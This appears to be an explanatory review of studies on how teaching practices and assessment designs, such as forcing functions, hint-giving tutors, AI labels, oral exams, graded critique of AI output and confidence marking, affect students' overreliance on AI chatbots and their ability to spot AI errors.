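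Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested how the timing of chatbot access affected essays by 393 American adults. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to use seven documents about a town's polluted water to write an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer. Some could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy the documents were.

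| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, but among those given 30 minutes, people who started alone scored about 1.2 points higher than those who started with it. No two groups differed significantly in essay scores at 30 minutes, but by a rough calculation the combined gap is unlikely to be due to chance. People who got the chatbot late scored no higher than those who never had it, though their essays were less one-sided.

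Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also judged the trustworthiness of the documents less accurately than those without it (34% correct against 44%). However, Zhi and colleagues found no cases in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore suggests that working alone first helps people think and remember, but it can't show whether doing so helps them catch AI errors. It also suggests that working alone first could backfire for a student who starts an essay the night before it is due, so teachers may do better to reserve class time for the first attempt.

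Students seem to accept that it matters whether they reason before or after consulting AI. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), students took a course in which they reasoned in groups before consulting AI at two set points. Afterward, 90% said that the timing made at least some difference to their learning. But we can't tell from this which order they thought was better, and the course had already taught them to see timing as important.

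### Deliberately weaker models

Teachers can also have students practise with a model that makes more mistakes. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) propose using one small enough to run on a student's laptop. They expect students to encounter errors often enough that checking becomes routine, while still getting useful help.

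Researchers tested this in a visual analytics course at Pennsylvania State University, using a small version of the Qwen 2.5 model. They randomly assigned students to one of three ways of working, and 42 students completed all three questionnaires during the course. The credibility score combines students' willingness to rely on AI with how much they think its output needs checking. The final scores below are adjusted for differences at the start.

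| Workflow | What students did | Final credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection first | Worked out their own approach before consulting the AI | 5.65 |
| Verification required | Used the AI at any point, then judged its output against course materials and justified what they kept | 6.22 |
| Unrestricted | Used the AI as they liked | 6.60 |

The only clear difference was that students in the reflection-first group ended up trusting AI less than those in the unrestricted group. The questionnaire can't show whether they accepted fewer errors or also rejected more correct answers.

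All three groups used the same weak model, so the trial doesn't test whether a weaker model teaches caution better than a strong one. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the unrestricted group's average credibility score had risen by the middle of the course even though the model often made mistakes. Students' workflow may affect their caution more than the choice of model does.

Students may also learn the wrong lesson when a small model makes things up. One concluded that bigger models must make up even more, although larger models generally make fewer mistakes. Students who are rightly wary of a laptop model will rely too little on a much better one if they are equally wary of it. A weaker model also gives slower and poorer help, which Islam and colleagues acknowledge can be frustrating.

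Their results so far are only questionnaire scores and written comments. They suggest that future studies use chat logs and revision histories to see what students actually check, vary the strength of the model, and follow students into later courses.

### Forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 American adults. One hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked to see it. Another made people answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

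Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. When it misidentified the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and 48% of the time with a forcing function, which kept the suggestion from appearing immediately. Forcing functions raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people working without AI got 49% on the same questions. The three forcing functions did not differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the suggestion is better than waiting for it.

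Forcing functions didn't improve performance overall. Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time without them and 57% with them. Since forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that people did worse with them when it was right, falling from about 72% to 67%. If the same rates held with an AI that is right 97% of the time, forcing functions would lower the total score by about four percentage points. This rough extrapolation suggests that designers should reserve them for tasks on which the AI often fails.

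People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan before it helped them write. An exercise focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most without adding mental effort, but people thought a "what if" exercise was more helpful. Student satisfaction is therefore a poor basis for choosing between such tools. A teacher could adapt the assumptions exercise by having students list the assumptions in an AI-written outline and mark which ones their sources support.

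Forced pauses may help some students more than others. On the full meal task, Buçinca and colleagues found a clear benefit only for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, people who don't enjoy it benefited by a similar amount when spotting the right ingredient.

### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking the AI against simply accepting its answer. An explanation gives people something to check, but if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem, many will accept the answer unchecked.

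When an AI is reliable, students will check its output only if its explanation makes checking take very little work. Suppose a student thinks catching an error is worth ten minutes of work, and the AI is right 97% of the time. Only 3% of her checks would find an error, so each check is worth an average of 18 seconds of work to her.

In five experiments with 731 people in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues had a simulated AI suggest the way out of a maze. Explanations of its suggestions made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes. In harder ones, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also accepted fewer when the explanations were easier to follow or when right answers paid more.

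An AI's solution to a maze is easy to check because following a marked route takes far less work than finding one. The same is true of some coursework. For example, a student who can't integrate a function can often differentiate the AI's answer and see whether she gets the original function back. But if a chatbot gives reasons why its summary of a long article is accurate, she has to read the article to check them. A tool that links each claim to the exact passage would help more if she opens the links.

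Showing people an AI's written reasoning can make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online answered questions about tutoring decisions, some of them with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, tutors got 66% of the questions wrong and the online group 76%. Adding the AI's reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting parts of the material made no clear difference. Reasoning that sounds good and takes effort to refute may persuade people. Few of these experiments involved students doing their own coursework, where a wrong answer can lower their marks but checking it may leave less time for other work.

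### Tutors that hold back the answer

A hint-giving tutor asks questions and offers partial steps so that the student has to supply the rest. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that works through problems step by step, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Study mode is the ordinary model with extra instructions, and OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* says the company wrote them with teachers and other specialists. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning, and Anthropic's Claude has a learning mode.

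Models don't always follow such instructions. *TeachLM* (2025) reports dozens of informal test conversations in which the three companies' modes often gave away answers, missed signs of confusion and relied on multiple-choice questions. The companies have since replaced those models, so today's modes may do better. Students can still open an ordinary chat when they want the answer.

In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) tested two tools with 153 students on a mathematical proof course at Carnegie Mellon University. One was a chatbot instructed to give hints instead of complete steps. The other commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. The researchers randomly assigned students to get both tools either early or after the second midterm exam.

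Students with early access scored 2.6 points higher on homework but about 2.5 points lower on the next exam, which they took without AI. The exam difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −5.6 to +0.7 points), but any benefit to exam scores was probably small.

Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about 3 points lower, after adjusting for earlier marks and confidence. Use of the feedback tool had no such association. This evidence isn't enough to support Chen and colleagues' recommendation against using open-ended chatbots as tutors, because students chose how much to use each tool, and those with less academic self-efficacy used both more. Some may have sent more messages because they were struggling with the new material. Requiring students to make an attempt first is still a sensible precaution, since nearly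 half of the chatbot's users began at least one session by asking for a full answer.

Students need to check hints as well as solutions, as one conversation shows. A student asked a chatbot why a method for counting five-card hands with exactly two jacks didn't give the accepted answer. The method required the other three cards to have different ranks, so it missed hands such as two jacks and a pair of sevens. The chatbot wrongly suggested that it counted some hands more than once. The student's method gives 84,480 hands, fewer than the correct 103,776, so comparing the totals would have exposed the chatbot's mistake. When students don't know the right answer, a false hint may be harder to catch than a false solution because it doesn't give them a final answer to test.

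Other trials also suggest that hints prevent harm more reliably than they improve learning. Students who used the guarded chatbot in the Turkish school trial avoided most of the loss in exam performance that the plain one caused. Chen and colleagues note that the hint-giving tutor in the Munich programming trial, like ChatGPT, produced no clear gain in knowledge.

In October 2025, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* noted that the commercial study modes still lacked systematic evaluation in live classrooms. Contractor and Reyes describe a later trial of Guided Learning in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, which used it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. In the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which involved 165 pupils at five British schools, human tutors supervised the AI's sessions. Neither setting is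 much like a student using study mode alone at home. OpenAI has also run a randomised study of study mode with more than 300 college students, but it was designed to measure learning, which can improve without students getting better at noticing the tool's errors.

### Labels and disclaimers

Labeling content as AI-generated can prompt students to check it. A label takes almost no effort to add, but students see the same one whether the content is right or wrong.

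*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for AI-generated content with 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, and used questionnaires from 54 of them. Each pupil saw six replies by AI accounts to social media posts and six news posts with AI-generated images. Half of the news stories were real and half were fake. A third of the pupils, chosen at random, saw no labels. Another group saw simple labels, such as "Image is AI-generated," and the last group saw more detailed ones, which included a notice that the AI had learned from many images and that readers should judge carefully.

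| Material | Simple label, compared with none | Detailed label, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Replies by AI accounts | More trust in the account and more willingness to interact | No clear change |
| News with AI images | Less trust in the content | Less willingness to share |

The same simple label therefore raised trust in conversation and lowered it in news. Pupils may have valued openness in a chat partner but seen an AI-generated picture as a bad sign in a news story. Eye-tracking showed that pupils spent more time on news posts with the simple label than on unlabelled ones, but less time on those with the detailed warning.

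These results are tentative because each group had only about 18 pupils and the researchers tested many outcomes. The main comparisons also combine real and fake stories, so they can't show whether labels helped pupils tell the two apart. No one counted how often pupils looked up a story.

Labels are even less useful inside a chatbot, where everything comes from AI. A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help a student decide whether to doubt a particular date or formula. A label could help more if it appeared only beside claims that the tool couldn't match to a source, but students might then assume that all unlabeled claims were correct.

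### What teachers encourage

Teachers can also influence what kind of help students ask AI for. *How Generative AI is Reshaping Learning, Agency, and Equity in Higher Education* (Aguilar, 2026) presents a survey of 1,015 American college students that distinguishes two kinds: instrumental help, which is using AI to learn, for example by asking for an explanation, and executive help, which is having it do the thinking.

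Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI reported seeking more instrumental help (help with learning to do the work themselves). Encouragement was also associated with seeking less executive help (having the work done for them), but only among students who trusted AI highly. Those students may have had the most room to cut back, because higher trust was otherwise associated with seeking more executive help. Students who felt more competent in their courses sought less executive help.

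Students who combined high trust with high perceived competence reported the most instrumental help-seeking, so they seem to use AI to learn. This is some evidence that the combination isn't dangerous. But the survey didn't test whether students accepted errors, and a student who asks for an explanation can still believe a false one.

The university's own account, *AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025), overstates the survey's findings by reporting that most students use AI for quick answers unless their professors direct them otherwise. The survey found a link between professors' encouragement and students' habits, but professors who encourage AI use may also teach different subjects or set different work. The abstract published in *How Students and Teachers Worldwide are Adapting to AI* (Price, 2025) links avoiding classmates with executive help, whereas Aguilar's later presentation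 links it with instrumental help.

Clear guidance takes little effort, so it is probably worth giving even on this evidence. A maths lecturer could ask students to paste in their own attempt and ask the AI which line is wrong, and could show them an example of a useful exchange. To encourage checking as well, the lecturer would have to ask students to test the AI's reply, for instance by substituting its answer back into the equation.

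### An exercise with ten answers

Students can test their judgement by predicting which AI answers are right and then checking them. The following exercise takes about an hour. It should be ungraded so that students have no reason to hide their doubts.

1. The teacher gives the class ten AI answers to questions from the course, covering several kinds of task.
2. Working alone, each student writes down how likely each answer is to be right, from 0% to 100%.
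3. Students check every answer against a textbook, the original source or their own calculation.
4. The teacher confirms the results, and students compare their confidence with the AI's accuracy.

The numbers below are invented and show one student's results in a statistics course.

| AI answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of standard error | 95% | Right |
| Mean of a set of numbers | 90% | Right |
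| Date of a well-known study | 90% | Wrong |
| Meaning of a p-value | 85% | Right |
| Page number for a quotation | 85% | Wrong |
| Value read from a graph | 80% | Wrong |
| Which test to use | 75% | Right |
| A step in a proof | 70% | Right |
| Summary of a set article | 70% | Right |
| Code for drawing a chart | 60% | Right |

Her confidence averaged 80% and the AI got 70% right, so she was a little overconfident. The bigger problem is that she was more confident in the wrong answers (85% on average) than in the right ones (78%). If she had checked only the five answers she doubted most, she would have found just one of the three errors. She seems to doubt answers that look difficult and trust short, specific facts. Next time she should look up dates and page numbers, however sure she feels.

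Ten answers are too few to measure the AI's reliability. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. Adding more students doesn't help, because they all judge the same ten answers. The class could repeat the exercise each week and keep a running total for each kind of task.

When a model is very accurate, students may get no practice at finding errors. If it is right 97% of the time, there is a 74% chance that ten randomly chosen answers will all be correct. The teacher can add some known errors, but should then tell the class that the set has more mistakes than usual. The weekly total should exclude answers the teacher chose because they were wrong.

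## How can graded assessment discourage overreliance?

Students have more reason to check AI output when they lose marks for its errors, and more reason to learn from it when they will have to explain the material later. Several assessment designs are meant to create these conditions. Most do more to protect the value of marks than to train students to spot errors, and none of the studies described below counted how many AI errors students accepted under these designs.

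### What marks for the finished product reward

If a mark depends only on the finished essay and AI writes good essays, handing in the AI's draft unread can be a rational choice. Suppose a chatbot's draft takes a student one hour and would get 65, while writing the essay herself takes ten hours and would get 68. If the essay is the whole grade, the nine extra hours earn her three marks. If a supervised exam on the same material counts for half the grade, and writing the essay herself raises her exam mark from 45 to 65, the nine hours earn her 11.5 marks.

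The exam rewards learning, but it gives her little reason to check the essay for errors. Suppose 97% of the claims in the AI's draft are right, and the marker notices one error in three and deducts two marks for it. Checking one claim then gains her 0.02 marks on average, so she would have to check 50 claims to gain one mark. She gains more from checking if markers catch more errors or deduct more for them. A lecturer could announce, for example, that she will look up five references from every essay and deduct heavily for any that don't exist.

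*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no robust rise in grades after ChatGPT's release in courses that rely on take-home essays and problem sets. Grades should have risen fastest in these courses if students were gaining marks by handing in AI's work. The study used the records of 138,386 University of Michigan students from 2016 to 2025 and ruled out an average effect larger than 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Studies in Israel and Texas found rises, but the Israeli one was about one mark in 100.

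This is evidence against the idea that AI has made high marks easy to get. But students can use AI to get the same marks in less time, which grades wouldn't show. Lecturers at Michigan had also been reducing the share of marks given for take-home work since before ChatGPT's release, which may have held grades down.

Competition for grades may make students more tempted to rely on AI. In MIT's *AI Committee Final Report* (August 2026), a committee of staff and students opposes limiting the number of A grades, because students set on a high average would then rely on AI more. The committee also discussed, as a thought experiment, abolishing grades, which would remove many of the incentives to cheat with AI. It based its recommendations on surveys, listening sessions and a review of other universities' policies, and did not test them in trials.

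### Wonkhe's research on assessment and AI use

*Trained to stop learning* (2026), a study by the British higher education news site Wonkhe, examined how students' AI use relates to the way their courses assess them. Wonkhe surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions through their students' unions. It also held focus groups with student representatives in February and March 2026.

Students who felt their course mainly rewarded outputs used AI at about twice the rate of those who felt it valued thinking. Only 21% said their course primarily rewarded thinking and reasoning, and 38% admitted they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources.

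In the focus groups, students who knew they would later have to show their understanding described questioning AI's answers and using it to test themselves. One biomedical science student argued with AI and had it quiz them when a module ended in an exam, but only wanted help finishing the work when a module had just coursework. Wonkhe concludes that knowing their understanding will be tested appears to change students' behaviour more reliably than any policy.

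The summary of the announcement by Dickinson and Marshall (2026) says that assessment design "determines" how students use AI, but the report itself claims only an association, and the research can't establish more than that. Students who are unhappy with a course may rate its assessment badly and also use AI to get through it. The focus group evidence consists of students' own accounts, and student representatives may be more engaged than their classmates. Wonkhe emphasises the contrast between a careful maths student with an exam ahead and a computing student who did her coursework on "autopilot". It says the exam was the only difference between them, but they were also studying different subjects.

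Wonkhe didn't measure whether students accepted wrong answers, and a student can reject wrong answers without learning much. One master's student in finance, who averaged 80%, used AI as much as possible on subjects they disliked. Their own contribution was checking the output for hallucinations, bias and anything else that might lower the grade.

### Securing marks and training judgement

An assessment can ensure that a grade reflects what the student can do, or it can train students to judge AI output, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, an exam taken without AI can't show whether a student would accept errors in AI output.

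| Design | What the student does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Permission levels | Keeps AI use within the limits set for the task | Explaining the rules |
| Supervised and open work | Uses AI freely in some tasks and shows what they have learned under supervision in others | Securing marks |
| Oral questioning | Explains and defends submitted work | Securing marks |
| Drafts and AI logs | Submits a record of how the work developed | Securing marks |
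| Graded critique | Finds and corrects errors in AI output | Training judgement |
| Confidence marking | States how likely each AI answer is to be right | Training judgement |

### Stated levels of permitted use

The best-known set of permission levels is the AI Assessment Scale. *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment* (2026) lists its current levels as no AI, AI planning, AI collaboration, full AI and AI exploration. In *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024) say the scale is meant to help teachers and students talk openly about appropriate use, and to help teachers redesign their assessments. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) found such graded categories of AI use in 31 of 55 institutional documents, including one Swiss scheme with nine levels.

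The main objection is that teachers can't enforce these levels. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call such changes "discursive" because they consist of instructions that students are free to ignore. They argue that "traffic light" policies create an "enforcement illusion" because, unlike real traffic lights, they have no enforcement behind them. They prefer structural changes, which alter the task itself so that it doesn't depend on students following instructions. *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025), a blog post on the paper, quotes their example of supervised writing in class, which limits AI use more than instructions for a take-home essay can.

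Even honest students may struggle to follow the levels. In *Categories. AI-use category systems everywhere*, Webb-Davies points out that writing doesn't divide neatly into parts where AI is allowed and parts where it isn't. A student who asks AI to help with an essay's structure may also get some of the essay's argument.

The MIT committee accepts that a ban on AI is "difficult to enforce reliably" and may lead to undetected violations and false accusations. It still proposes that lecturers choose from four policies (unrestricted use, limited support, required use and prohibition), and suggests marking them with traffic light icons. Students had told the committee that the existing guidance was confusing. The committee also wants every policy to include a reason tied to what the course teaches, because it thinks this will persuade students better than simply calling AI use cheating.

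iNews24's *AI 쓰는 대학생 늘자* (2026) ("As more university students use AI") reports a similar proposal from research that Park Nam-gi and Song Hyun-jin took part in for South Korea's education ministry. Universities would decide in advance what AI use each assignment permits and state it in their regulations, the syllabus and the submission system. Where an assignment allowed some AI, students would submit their work with a record of which tools they used and where.

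This would help students who want to follow the rules but can't find out what they are. One of Wonkhe's participants asked her department what an assignment allowed, and it sent her to the academic integrity lead. He also ran the module, but he told her to ask the academic integrity lead, which was his own role. She gave up on AI and stayed up all night doing the work by hand.

In *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, Carrigan replies to Corbin and colleagues that stated rules are useful even though they don't solve the problem. They make it easier for staff and students to discuss AI, and let universities target misconduct procedures more precisely. But unenforced rules put the students who obey them at a disadvantage. Wonkhe reports in an appendix to its research that 85% of students from lower-occupation backgrounds consider the assignment guidelines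 when deciding how to use AI, compared with 61% of those from professional and managerial backgrounds.

Setting levels of permitted AI use does little to stop students from accepting AI's errors, because a student who uses AI only for planning can still build an essay on a false claim. *The Impact of AI on Educational Assessment* (2025) describes a level at which the student has AI complete part of the work and then verifies it. This makes checking part of the assignment, but a teacher who sees only the finished work can't tell whether the student checked the AI's part.

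### Supervised work alongside open work

The University of Sydney has stopped trying to restrict AI in unsupervised work. Under its two-lane approach, "secure" assessments such as exams, in-class writing and in-person oral assessments check what students have learned, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. "Open" assessments are meant to help students learn, so students may use any AI they like, and teachers advise them on which uses help.

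The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* predicts that students who bypass learning in open work will fail the secure assessments. The prospect of failing should deter them only if the secure assessment covers the same material and comes soon enough to worry them. But Sydney recommends spreading secure assessments across a degree, and some units may have none. A first-year student may see little connection between this week's report and a test months later in a different unit.

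The University of Sydney still gives marks for open work because it believes that marks encourage effort. According to its *Why feedback matters (and matters more) for open assessments*, about 75% of its assessments are open, and about 48% of all marks go to open written, creative and similar work. Markers are supposed to judge the quality of this work without guessing whether AI wrote it. This avoids false accusations, but a good AI draft that the student never read will get a good mark. Sydney wants markers to reward reasoning and judgement over polish, though current models can often imitate reasoning and judgement too. It also suggests making open work pass or fail, which would reduce what students gain from a better AI draft but could reduce their effort.

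Relying more on supervised exams has its own drawbacks. The MIT committee warns that it gives students less incentive to work through difficult problem sets and projects, and that timed tests leave little time for careful thought. *Beyond Scales* (Furze, 2026) reports that some schools already use the two-lane approach to justify high-stakes exams. Banning technology from the exam room may also disadvantage disabled students who depend on assistive tools. AI glasses and other wearables make supervised exams harder to secure. Phillip Dawson, who co-wrote *Talk is cheap*, has admitted to a "secret worry" that universities won't find a good enough alternative to keeping AI out of some assessments.

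### Questioning students about their work

In an oral assessment, a student explains submitted work and answers questions about it. The MIT committee recommends oral exams and take-home assignments paired with conversations in class. Students who relied on AI instead of thinking through the work themselves are likely to struggle to explain it. One PhD student in art and design told Wonkhe that she couldn't remember her own topic when she had to present it, because she had "depended on GPT to know for me".

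Questioning students exposes missing knowledge more easily than false beliefs. A student who has carefully learned a false claim from AI can explain it fluently, and an examiner who asks only for explanations may be impressed. The examiner should also ask how the student knows the claim is true, or which parts of the AI's draft she rejected and why.

A 15-minute conversation with each of 200 students takes 50 hours, not counting the time to schedule them and agree on marks. The MIT committee expects teaching assistants and class time to become more central to assessment, and asks whether classes should be smaller. Questioning a random fifth of the students would take ten hours and still give everyone a reason to prepare, but it may seem unfair if only those questioned can lose marks.

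Oral exams can also test nerves instead of understanding. One mature student told Wonkhe that an interview-style assessment distressed many classmates and didn't reflect the student's own knowledge, because they express themselves better on paper. An architecture student wanted one-to-one conversations but found presentations nerve-racking. A short conversation about written work, with a practice session and adjustments for students who need them, should be fairer than a presentation in front of the class.

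A presentation is also easier to prepare with AI, because a student can memorise a script. HEPI's *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education* warns that simply replacing written work with oral presentations can reproduce the same problems. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR* includes online oral exams among the assessments that AI puts at risk.

### Drafts, logs and declarations

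Lecturers can also ask for evidence of how students produced their work. The MIT committee suggests having students write on a platform that saves earlier versions and submit that history. If a student finishes a task in a few minutes when it usually takes hours, the lecturer has reason to ask about it.

Chrysanthos Dellarocas of Boston University proposes what Academica's *Breaking and rebuilding the assessment model in an AI world* describes as a "game tape" of the student's work. Instructors would use AI to track and summarise the work over time and to generate individual questions for checks during the semester. He warns that such changes could widen inequality between universities with different resources, according to Boston University's *AI Will Break Assessment Before It Fixes It* (2026).

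A student can fake evidence of their writing process by asking a chatbot for a rough draft, two revisions and a reflection on what changed. Even an honest log reveals little about overreliance, because it records edits but not whether the student checked a fact in a printed textbook. *How (not) to use the AI Assessment Scale* (2025) recommends only "light process evidence", which seems sensible given these limits.

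Declarations rely even more on honesty. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) proposes task-specific forms on which students say how they used AI within the permitted limits. Specific questions should be easier to answer than a general one, but students will still hesitate to tell the truth if they think they will lose marks for it. One languages student told Wonkhe that they avoided AI partly because declaring it could affect their marks, and a business student felt pushed to sign a false statement. Wonkhe states in its headline findings that declarations catch "none of the heavy users", but in its discussion it says only that heavy users are "presumably" the least likely to declare honestly.

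Corbin and colleagues suggest checkpoints at which students discuss their developing ideas in person, and linked assignments in which each task builds on the student's earlier work. Linked assignments could discourage overreliance directly. If a student uses a false figure from AI in her first report and has to base a calculation on it in the second, missing the error lowers her grade on both.

### Marking the critique of AI output

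Lecturers can instead give students an AI answer and grade them on finding the errors, correcting them and showing the evidence. The MIT committee's "required use" policy allows for tasks like this, since it lists criticising a model's output among its aims.

Rewarding students only for finding errors teaches them to be suspicious. Suppose an AI answer contains ten claims, of which four are wrong. A student who marks all ten as wrong finds every error without any judgement at all. A fairer score subtracts the share of right claims she rejects from the share of wrong claims she rejects:

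score = (wrong claims rejected ÷ all wrong claims) − (right claims rejected ÷ all right claims)

Rejecting everything then scores 1 − 1 = 0, and accepting everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. A student who rejects three of the four wrong claims and one of the six right ones scores 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58. Students therefore earn marks for telling wrong claims from right ones, not for general distrust. The lecturer should also give marks for the corrections.

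At home, a student can ask another chatbot to write the critique. The simplest remedy is to set the task in a supervised room with textbooks but no AI, which prevents this and tests the student's own judgement. However, a short passage chosen by the lecturer is easier to check than AI text in ordinary coursework. Students know that the passage probably contains errors, and don't have to decide whether checking is worth their time.

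### Marks for accurate confidence

Confidence marking asks students how likely each AI answer is to be right, and rewards those whose confidence matches the results. It works only if students do best by stating what they really believe. One suitable rule gives a penalty for each answer:

penalty = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the student's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 if the AI's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

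| Stated confidence | Penalty if the answer is right | Penalty if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

A student who is 90% confident in a wrong answer loses 0.81, more than twice as much as one who is 60% confident in it. To see why honesty pays, suppose she really believes that an answer has a chance q of being right. Her expected penalty is:

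q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Suppose a student writes down the probability that a claim is true, and her penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Her expected penalty is lowest when she writes the probability she actually believes. If she is 70% sure, her expected penalty is 0.21 for writing 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Using the absolute difference without squaring it would encourage exaggeration, because her expected penalty would be 0.42 for writing 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

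The statistics student who rated ten AI answers in the ungraded exercise described earlier would have an average penalty of 0.261. If she had written 50% beside every answer, her average penalty would have been slightly lower, at 0.25. More than four-fifths of the 0.261 comes from the three wrong answers she trusted.

The rule gives students little reason to check a very reliable model. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a student who writes 97% beside every answer without reading any has an average penalty of 0.029, so checking can lower her penalty by at most that much. If 30% of the answers are wrong, writing 70% beside each gives an average penalty of 0.21, so checking can help her about seven times as much. Lecturers should therefore include many errors and vary the proportion without announcing it.

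Students who are new to probabilities may lose marks for misunderstanding the scale, so they need practice before their ratings count towards a grade. The rule also requires answers that are clearly right or wrong. For an essay, a lecturer could have students rate their confidence in five factual claims, which the lecturer then checks. Students working at home would have reason to look the claims up first, which is the habit the lecturer wants to encourage.

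### Whether higher stakes reduce overreliance

Experiments outside coursework suggest that higher stakes can reduce overreliance, but not reliably. Financial incentives reduced it in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, but they didn't stop people following faulty answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and made people only slightly more careful with Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. Marks matter more to most students than a few cents, but a student who can't recognise an error won't find it just because more marks depend on it.

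Changing an assessment's format doesn't guarantee that students will find it suitable. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 73.2% of students thought assessment had adapted to AI, but only 46.3% considered it appropriate now that AI use is widespread. The paper suggests oral explanations, draft rationales and comparisons of AI answers with verified ones, and says universities should test whether these methods work in each subject and how much staff time they take.

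Such a test would be fairly easy to run with graded critique and confidence marking, because both record which errors each student accepted. A department could randomly assign seminar groups to one of these designs or to ordinary essay marking for a term, then give every group the same AI draft with planted errors and compare how many each group left in.
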